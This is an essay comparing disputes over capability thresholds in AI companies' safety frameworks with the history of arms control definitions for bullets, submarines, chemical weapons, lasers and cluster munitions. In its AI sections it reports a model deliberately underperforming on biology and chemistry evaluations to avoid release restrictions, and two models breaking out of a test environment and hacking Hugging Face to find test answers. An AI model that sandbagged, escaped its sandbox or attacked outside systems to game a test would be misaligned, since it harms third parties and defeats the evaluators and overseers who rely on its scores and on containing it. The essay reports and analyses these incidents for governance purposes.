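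One of the tests, the cyber range, has the model attack simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. The model passes a scenario if it succeeds once in 16 attempts, which is a low bar for an ability that is supposed to include consistency. The simulated networks also have no defenders to notice and stop an attack. The model solved none of the multi-stage attacks in a separate test run by the security firm Irregular.

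The biology results conflicted too. All the models OpenAI compared did better than the median expert at troubleshooting virology experiments but worse at correcting published laboratory procedures. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology, as it had the other models in the GPT-5 series. It ruled out High for AI research. The model did slightly worse than its predecessor at diagnosing 20 problems that had each delayed OpenAI's researchers by at least a day.

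Ruling out an ability also depends on getting the model to do its best. OpenAI counts a refusal to answer as a success in its biology tests, so that refusals do not make a model seem less capable than it is. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, its written reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its release. Even occasional underperformance makes a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability.

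OpenAI has responded to better models by adding harder scenarios to its cyber range. A company can also apply the safeguards to every new model, or let experts judge how close a model is to the threshold. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Disputes continue even when a rule sets a number. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a rule that xAI adopted in August 2025, which barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a public honesty test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%. Like a chip designed just below an export limit, that model satisfies the rule, but its score is weak evidence of whether it is safe.

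A company must also decide which versions of a model to test. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. Deep Think's score on a reasoning test rose to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for a new assessment after a "material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, Google said the assessment of the older model still applied, then added that it had done further safety tests. Under the April version of the framework, a large improvement requires a full reassessment only if Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe.

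### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's framework lists four safeguards for a model at the High level in cybersecurity. One is protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions), to be in place before "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI's staff were already using GPT-5.3-Codex. The company monitored this use, but acknowledged in the system card that the monitoring reviewed the model's actions only afterwards and would not meet the standard for such a safeguard.

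The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. OpenAI replied that the safeguard was necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and promised to clarify the intended meaning.

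The framework's text partly supports OpenAI. In its table, the column describing the risk mentions models that could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but the next column, which lists the safeguards, omits that condition. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project held that OpenAI had a duty to clear up any confusion before the launch.

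OpenAI's reading creates a further difficulty because it defines long-range autonomy in nearly the same way as part of High cyber ability. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out enough steps, without human direction, to realise a High threat such as a cyberattack. High cyber ability includes automating attacks from start to finish. OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cyber ability, and took precautions against outsiders misusing it. Yet it concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy, while admitting that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes for one.

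Some evidence suggested otherwise. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, although the center's experts had assigned those tasks. OpenAI replied that its Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the results of the substitute tests. The wording may have been ambiguous, but treating doubt as a reason for caution about one ability and not the other is harder to justify.

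The complaint mattered legally because California's SB 53 had taken effect in January, so OpenAI could face penalties for breaking its own published framework. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. The California Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If the state brought a case, a court would have to interpret a rule that OpenAI had written and then explained on the day it released the model.

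In May, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document to show how its practices met California's law and the EU's code of practice. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. If California now judges OpenAI by the newer document, violating the Preparedness Framework alone may no longer break the law.

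### Whether OpenAI's models had become "Critical"

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Several safety experts told Fortune that this seemed to meet OpenAI's definition of Critical (Nolan, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). The models had also reportedly worked on their own for days, which made it hard to argue that they lacked long-range autonomy.

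The definition again left room for dispute. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models had crossed the threshold on a plain reading. But he acknowledged that OpenAI might argue the definition requires a more serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. A model also qualifies if it carries out a new strategy against a well-defended target after receiving only a general goal. This second criterion seems closer to what happened, though OpenAI could still dispute whether the strategy was new or the target well defended.

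OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models were Critical. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in another model, Astra, which had not taken part in the hack. It had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High.

For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Read literally, the duty to halt ends once the company has specified the safeguards, even if it has not shown that they work, so a company could end it the same day by publishing new standards.

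The threshold nonetheless had practical effects. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run remained on hold, and monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. OpenAI attributed these steps to both the Hugging Face hack and the early results on Astra, so the effect of the threshold alone is hard to determine. The company also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

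California opened a formal investigation of the hack in August and then served a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also alleges public nuisance. A court could decide whether OpenAI endangered the public without deciding what "Critical" means, but the claim that OpenAI deceived people about safety could make the framework's wording relevant again.

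### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Early versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if a model was about to reach a new danger level and adequate safeguards weren't ready. A new version replaced that arrangement on 24 February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

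Its main argument is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Britain's military delegates reasoned similarly when they advised signing the ban on expanding bullets only if everyone else did. Anthropic added some commitments that depend on what its competitors do, but warned that it would often lack the information to know whether those commitments applied.

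Anthropic also admits that it cannot yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. In the new policy, it therefore asks developers to make a strong argument that their models are safe. For the risk of sabotage by an AI system, the policy allows this argument to "rely heavily on capability limitations" at first, although such an argument gets weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic recognises that companies may differ greatly over what makes a good argument, and recommends that third parties eventually decide which arguments are adequate. In the meantime, it publishes a risk report every three to six months.

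Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, takes Karnofsky's account as evidence that companies should not judge their own compliance. She cites the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. She also objects that Anthropic wrote a thinner document for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. The document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow.

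Anthropic's argument about competition explains why a promise to pause puts a company at a disadvantage, but it was equally true when Anthropic made the promise in 2023. Since then, models have come close enough to the thresholds for the promise to matter. Karnofsky's point is stronger. If passing a threshold no longer stops development, the staff who assess a model have less reason to interpret the threshold narrowly, and Anthropic's reports may become more honest. However, admitting that a model has passed a threshold now has fewer consequences.

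The one remaining automatic consequence is that an outside reviewer must see a fuller version of the risk report if a model passes the AI research threshold and Anthropic removes important information from the public version. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has passed the threshold.

### A threshold set by the NSA

The federal government has created a capability threshold that companies do not control. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, officials must develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no figure for compute or revenue. An efficient model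 from a small company could therefore qualify, and even a huge model would not if its cyber skills were weak.

The consequences are mild. A developer may ask the government whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order says it does not authorise compulsory licences or approvals. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this voluntary approach leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow or 30 days is too short. It also notes that the administration has used compulsion elsewhere, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

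Officials had until 1 August to set up the benchmark and the voluntary scheme. Little is public about how they have used either. In an announcement about Astra six days after the deadline, OpenAI promised testing with government agencies but did not mention the order or say whether Astra was a covered model.

Secrecy helps keep test results accurate. Companies can train on a public test, deliberately or by accident, and a model may then score well on it without being as capable on other tasks. OpenAI already keeps some of its biology questions unpublished for this reason. If a high score brings unwelcome duties, a company could train its model to fail a public test. A classified cyber test can also use real weaknesses that would help attackers if published.

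But keeping the threshold secret removes most of what makes a rule useful. A developer cannot work out in advance whether its model will be covered, as it could with a compute limit, so it has to ask. Outsiders cannot tell whether the test is saturated, whether the NSA has changed the threshold or whether officials treat two companies alike. The NSA also conducts its own cyber operations, so it has an interest in seeing the most capable models early.

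The government could publish which abilities it tests and how it scores them, and keep only the individual problems secret. A company could still train its model to do badly on that kind of problem, but outsiders could at least argue about whether the threshold was in the right place. While the scheme is voluntary, secrecy does developers little harm, because they can stay out. If Congress made the scheme compulsory, companies would have to obey a definition they could not read.

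## Do disputed definitions cause rules to fail?

Usually the text of a disputed definition is public and the parties disagree about what it covers, as the naval powers did about merchant ships before their submarine rules collapsed in the Second World War. The argument for blaming the definition is that disagreement about the category lets each party treat its own conduct as permitted, and the others see this and stop complying. If that is right, better drafting could save many rules. But if governments break rules because obeying would put them at too great a disadvantage, a better definition only makes it easier to see who broke them.

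### Testing each step

Rules can fail even when nobody disputes their definitions. The interwar naval treaties defined a ton precisely, but the treaty system still ended when Japan withdrew over the size of its fleet.

Parties use vague terms to excuse what they want to do, but they may not believe the excuse. Britain, for example, knowingly exploited the unclear category of armed merchant ships. In 1914 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, told Parliament that these ships carried guns only for defence and were not allowed to fight warships. Britain's ambassador assured the United States that they would never fire first. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) contrasts these statements with Britain's instructions to its captains, which required them to open fire on a submarine that was clearly chasing their ship with hostile intentions,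 even if it had not yet attacked.

One side's breach does not always lead the other to stop complying. Germany loosened its submarine orders in 1939 partly in response to British conduct, but accusations of dum-dum use in the First World War did not lead either side to abandon the ban on expanding bullets.

The last step is the weakest, because the submarine rules also failed for ships whose status was fairly clear. A neutral freighter sailing alone was a merchant ship by almost any definition, yet Germany sank such ships in its declared zones. The American order of December 1941 applied to Japanese ships regardless of how they behaved.

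The London conference of 1930 could have explicitly excluded armed merchant ships from protection or included them, but either definition would have changed who was to blame more than what happened at sea. If it had agreed that a gun, a convoy or a radio report ended a ship's protection, Britain could have kept its ships unarmed, but they would have been safe only if German commanders surfaced to give a warning, at great risk to their submarines. Britain would probably have armed the ships anyway, and Germany could then have sunk most of them lawfully. The rule would have been broken less often, but it would have protected hardly anyone. If the conference had instead protected armed ships, German commanders would have had even more reason to break the rule.

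### What the weapon is worth

In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, the American law professor Watts (2015) explains the record of weapons rules mostly without reference to their wording. He looks at six properties of a weapon: its effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether field hospitals can treat the wounds it causes, whether it upsets the balance of power, and how notorious it is. He thinks effectiveness may matter most, especially when a weapon reaches targets that others cannot.

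These criteria correctly predict that submarines would resist regulation. Submarines could reach the ships of a navy that was stronger on the surface, the major powers had many of them by the Second World War, and they threatened British supremacy. Their notoriety, however, was a reason to expect regulation to succeed. The American delegation at Washington received about 400,000 letters and telegrams in favour of limits and 4,000 in favour of unrestricted use. Public opinion may have helped produce the treaty, but it did not make navies obey the rules in war.

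The criteria fit bullets less well. Army surgeons are used to treating bullet wounds, every army has bullets, and Watts calls small-arms ammunition exceptionally resistant to regulation. Yet he finds that states have kept the ban on expanding bullets relatively well. A 1928 study quoted in Crootof's (2015) law review article on autonomous weapons attributes compliance to the bullets' inefficiency. That is hard to reconcile with Britain's reluctance to give them up, or with the police forces that still prefer them.

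Crootof lists eight traits of successful bans, and one explains the bullet case better. States give up a weapon more readily when they can achieve the same military aim by other means. The pointed bullet soon gave armies such a substitute, so a government that obeyed the ban lost little, even if the dum-dum was effective. The relevant measure is the forbidden weapon's advantage over the best permitted one.

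The definition helps determine that difference. If the 1899 ban had covered tumbling bullets, armies would have given up far more by obeying it. States have kept the category narrow. At meetings between 1997 and 2001, they rejected a proposal for an international facility to test the wounds bullets cause. The low military value of expanding bullets helps explain why the ban survived, and that value was low partly because the definition left armies a good substitute.

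Landmines are a cleaner test because the Ottawa Convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine has stayed the same since 1997. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS*, several eastern European states have nevertheless taken or considered steps to leave the convention. They came to value mines more, probably because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### Clear lines, retaliation and inspection

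Scharre and Lamberth give wording a larger role than Watts does. They attribute a rule's success to desirability and feasibility. Desirability is how horrible a weapon seems compared with its military value. Feasibility depends on whether the rule's limits are clear, whether armies can comply in practice, whether states can check on each other, and how many states have to agree.

Scharre and Lamberth emphasise how hard it was for commanders to comply with the limits on submarines. They are right that problems defining a submarine did not cause the limits to fail, but the disputed term was "merchant ship", so this does not show that definitions were irrelevant. They themselves also blame the lack of a clear line that both sides could recognise.

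The idea of such a line comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who called it a focal point. He argued that enemies can most easily keep to limits that are simple and do not depend on degree. They can observe a ban on all gas without negotiating, but to allow some gas they would have to settle how much, where and against whom. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany used no gas against each other, but their restraint in bombing cities broke down. Bombing some targets was lawful, and when German aircraft hit central London by mistake, Britain retaliated. Each side then saw its own raids as a response to the other's.

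On this theory, a ban on a whole weapon should last longer than a rule limiting its targets, which is what happened with bullets and submarines. The theory also explains why the ambiguity in the bullet ban did so little damage, since a quartermaster could recognise a dum-dum without deciding whether "such as" introduced examples or a definition.

The early history of gas weapons shows that a loophole may not matter much either. A separate declaration of 1899 banned projectiles whose sole object was to spread poisonous gas. In 1915 Germany released gas from canisters, which were not projectiles. But both sides soon also fired gas shells, which the declaration clearly covered. Closing the loophole in 1899 might have removed Germany's excuse, but it would probably not have kept gas out of the war.

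Fear of retaliation better explains why gas was not used on the battlefield in World War II. Scharre and Lamberth point out that Germany used gas extensively, but never against a power that could respond in kind. They think this fear matters far more than whether an agreement is legally binding. A British threat to retaliate with submarines carried less weight, because Germany depended less than Britain on imports by sea.

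Inspection matters most where secret cheating would bring a large advantage. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty, though weaker predecessors had significant failures. The bullet ban has never had inspectors, but a secret stock of expanding bullets, unlike a secret nuclear arsenal, would hardly change the course of a war. Lena Trabucco, who studies military law at the University of Copenhagen, cites expanding bullets as an example of how fragile the law is when enforcement is weak. The record of compliance suggests that enforcement was less necessary for bullets than she implies.

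### The consensus rule

The consensus rule only partly explains the outcome of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, since states agreed to ban blinding lasers under the same convention and procedure. It does not explain why some governments were reluctant.

Sauer argues in *Stepping back from the brink* that autonomous weapons are difficult to regulate because diplomats need new language and states are reluctant to give up the military value of autonomy. The description agreed in September 2026 largely solved the language problem but did not lead to treaty negotiations. This is fairly strong evidence that military value was the larger obstacle.

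In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his criteria to the same question and concluded that states were unlikely to accept specific rules in the near future. He gave particular weight to uncertainty about the weapons' effectiveness. A government that does not know how useful a weapon will be has reason to resist both a ban and a definition that would make a ban easier to write.

### Chemical weapons: a purpose and a list

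Negotiators have sometimes found wording that let a rule survive disagreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines chemical weapons mainly by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and keeps only types and amounts that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Chlorine is lawful for treating drinking water but is a chemical weapon when put in a bomb meant to choke people. A laboratory may keep a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but ten tonnes would be far more than that purpose requires.

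The convention also lists particular chemicals in three schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what international inspectors may examine. Crootof cites these schedules as a model of clarity, because they show governments what they are giving up and make violations easier to identify. But a chemical can be a weapon without being on the list, so an army may not use a new poison just because the drafters had never heard of it.

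The parties can change the schedules without renegotiating the treaty. A change recommended by the convention's executive council is approved unless a party objects within 90 days. If one does, all the parties decide at their next conference. In November 2019 the parties made the first additions to the schedules, including groups of nerve agents known as Novichoks. One of these agents had poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury the year before. Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal under the general purpose criterion, but listing the agents brought them under the rules on declarations and inspections.

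A definition based on purpose is hard to check, because inspectors can measure a chemical but have to infer what its owner plans to do with it. It also lets police use tear gas on rioters but bars soldiers from using it against enemy troops as a method of warfare. Scharre and Lamberth call this perverse, since the law lets soldiers shoot the same troops. One defence of the ban is that "no gas" is easier to keep to than a rule that permits some gases, and that troops under attack may not be able to tell which gas is being used.

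The definition has not guaranteed membership or compliance. Egypt and North Korea never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Israel signed but did not ratify it. Syria joined in 2013 and later used chemical weapons. The Syrian attacks are hard to blame on the wording, because the general purpose criterion plainly covers chlorine bombs. Scharre and Lamberth argue that the government used these weapons because it did not fear that its opponents would retaliate.

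### Blinding lasers: what the designer intended

Sweden proposed banning blinding lasers at the talks that led to the CCW, but other states refused. They disagreed about whether blinding an enemy soldier was needlessly cruel when killing him was lawful. They also feared losing the lasers that armies use to measure distances and mark targets. The United States strongly resisted limits until 1995, when the parties adopted a protocol on blinding lasers.

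The protocol avoided the second problem by banning only laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. An army may keep a rangefinder that occasionally blinds someone, a laser that attacks optical equipment, and a "dazzler" that blinds people temporarily. The ban also covers weapons designed to blind permanently as one of several combat functions, so it is slightly broader than Crootof's description of it as limited to weapons whose primary purpose is blinding.

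Outsiders cannot easily check what a weapon's designers intended. In 1995, Human Rights Watch identified at least ten laser weapons under development for the US Army, which Watts describes as apparently aimed mainly at optical systems. A laser that destroys a gunsight could also blind the soldier looking through it, but would be lawful if designed only to destroy gunsights. The protocol also protects only "unenhanced vision", so it does not cover a laser designed to blind people using binoculars.

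A Just Security article objects that bans on particular technologies rest on assumptions that can quickly go out of date. Supporters of the laser ban said that blinded soldiers could never recover, but treatments for blindness are improving. The protocol defines permanent blindness as loss of sight that nobody can reverse or correct. Under that definition, better medicine could gradually reduce the number of injuries that count as permanent blindness, even if the lasers stay the same.

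The ban has nevertheless lasted. By 2015 it had 104 parties, although the states that had not joined included North and South Korea, Iran, Egypt and Syria. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth wrote that no military had fielded blinding lasers. They attribute this partly to the narrow definition, which left armies other ways to disable an enemy. Watts similarly suggests that the lasers offered little advantage over other weapons that need a direct line of sight.

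Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presents the laser ban as a model for banning autonomous weapons before armies have them. Crootof replied in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) that the comparison overlooks crucial differences. Her longer article explains that armies already use autonomous weapons, so a ban would take away weapons they rely on. No army relied on blinding lasers in 1995. The laser ban's "specifically designed" test would also be weak for a drone whose software can find targets with or without an operator.

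### Cluster munitions: a simple ban with a long definition

A cluster munition scatters small explosive submunitions over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. After governments failed to agree on a ban in the CCW, Norway started separate talks whose rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The talks produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008.

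Its parties promise never to use cluster munitions under any circumstances. The bargaining took place over the definition, which covers munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It leaves out munitions that release smoke or flares, those meant only for air defence, and those designed to produce electrical or electronic effects. It also excludes any weapon that meets all of these conditions:

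- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each can detect and attack a single target.
- Each has an electronic device to destroy itself.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

A weapon must meet all the conditions to fall outside the category, so a manufacturer cannot exempt an old cluster bomb just by adding a self-destruct device. The conditions are proxies for the number of unexploded submunitions a weapon leaves behind. In the Kosovo war of 1999, American and British aircraft reportedly dropped 2,000 cluster bombs containing 380,000 submunitions. At a failure rate of 5%, that would leave 19,000 unexploded, an average of 9.5 per bomb. A munition with nine submunitions and the same failure rate would leave about one unexploded submunition for every two munitions fired.

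The definition also exempts weapons that some of the negotiating governments owned. Australia, for example, made sure it could keep an advanced artillery shell. Governments that can afford such weapons gave up less than those with only older ones. One condition of the exemption requires a submunition to find its own target, the ability that worries many delegates in the talks on autonomous weapons.

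By 2015 the convention had 93 parties, including many NATO members, but China, Russia, India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan and the United States had not joined. The treaty lets its parties fight alongside allies that still use cluster munitions. Crootof argues that it is difficult to call a ban successful if the states that make or use the weapon do not join. That is a fair objection to claims of worldwide success, although the treaty does require its parties to destroy their stocks. The two-thirds rule let states adopt a text without the major military powers, but those powers remained free not to join.

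Scharre and Lamberth think the drafters cleverly combined a simple promise with complicated exceptions. This approach probably works better for stored weapons than for ships at sea, because officials can check a shell against the definition in peacetime, whereas a submarine commander had to classify a ship within minutes.

### Comparing the cases

| Category | Type of definition | Who judges | How states can revise it | Value of the forbidden option | Result |
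|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding bullet | Effect, with examples of construction | Each army; occasionally a court | New agreement | Low once armies had tumbling bullets | Mostly obeyed, though permitted bullets cause similar wounds |
| Merchant ship | Status and conduct | Submarine commander; a court after the war | New agreement | Very high in a war on trade | Navies abandoned the rule |
| Capital ship | Weight and gun size | Each government | Further conferences | High, but costly to build | Limits lasted about 14 years, with some cheating |
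| Chemical weapon | Purpose, with lists of chemicals | Governments and international inspectors | Simplified procedure for the lists | Moderate | Nearly all states joined; some serious violations |
| Blinding laser | Designer's intention | Each government | Consensus | Low, because dazzlers remain lawful | No known use in war |
| Cluster munition | Construction and function, with cumulative exclusions | Each government | Two-thirds vote of the parties | High for states with large stocks | Many states joined; major military powers did not |

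Whether a rule succeeds or fails tracks the value of the forbidden option more closely than the type of definition. The widely obeyed ban on expanding bullets and the cluster munitions treaty that major powers rejected both define weapons partly by their construction. Chemical weapons are an important exception to this pattern. Even the threat of gas gives an advantage, because it forces enemy soldiers to wear masks that make it harder to see, breathe and aim, yet most states gave up chemical weapons.

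The columns also affect each other. Governments narrowed the laser and cluster munition definitions to keep weapons they valued, which made the treaties easier to accept. Governments can therefore use a dispute about wording to bargain over how much to give up. If they find an acceptable definition, the dispute may even help the rule succeed. If every useful definition would prohibit something an important government refuses to give up, more drafting is unlikely to help.

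### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that no outside body can force states to keep an arms control agreement, so they usually rely on reciprocity. By contrast, courts can interpret a state's AI law and order a company to comply. If one developer breaks the law, its competitors still have to follow it. The argument that one party's breach leads the others to breach is therefore weaker for domestic law than for arms control.

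It doesn't remove the problem for voluntary commitments. Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause resembles a government's fear of disarming alone. But a legislature can increase the penalties companies face for disobeying, whereas no authority could do this to the British or German navy in 1939. California's maximum civil penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, so it may not change much by itself, but the state could raise it.

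AI models also change much faster than most weapons. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention first added chemicals to its schedules 26 years after the treaty opened for signature. The delay was tolerable because the general purpose criterion already covered new poisons. An AI law that relied only on a list of dangerous models could miss a new one within months.

Copying the arms control definitions would also be difficult. Scharre and Lamberth advise governments that ban a weapon in advance to focus on its intended purpose, since technical details may change. But nobody designs a general-purpose model to help people make biological weapons, even if it can. Scharre and Lamberth also note that "no AI" is less clear than "no gas", because people disagree about what AI is and armies use it for tasks as ordinary as predicting when equipment needs maintenance.

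An international treaty on AI would have more in common with the older cases. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* is cautiously optimistic that states could verify limits on training runs that need a great deal of computing power. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) supports agreements on military AI but acknowledges that they may bring little security without credible verification. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on several limits during the Cold War, when their interests conflicted sharply. This history does not support the view, cited in the 2026 paper, that arms control is futile because it cannot change conflicting interests.

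### How much a few cases can show

Six cases are too few to separate all the possible causes. Watts lists six properties and Crootof eight, so some combination will fit almost any result. Watts acknowledges that politics, timing and even personalities can outweigh a weapon's technical properties, and Crootof accepts that each successful ban was partly a happy coincidence.

The cases are not independent either. The ban on expanding bullets followed an earlier one on exploding bullets, and the campaign against cluster munitions borrowed methods from the campaign against landmines. Judging a weapon's military value afterwards also risks circular reasoning, because we may infer that a weapon was unimportant from the fact that armies gave it up, and then use its unimportance to explain why they did. Britain's insistence in 1899 that it needed its new bullet is useful because it shows what a government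 believed before anyone knew how the ban would turn out.

Records from the time can partly make up for the small number of cases. The minutes of the Washington conference show delegates choosing not to define "merchant ship", and wartime orders show what navies did with that freedom. A few cases can also disprove a general claim. The bullet ban shows that a rule can survive a disputed definition, and the naval treaties show that a rule with a precise definition can fail. These cases cannot show how often a better definition would save a rule, because that would require comparing many similar agreements that differed mainly in their wording.
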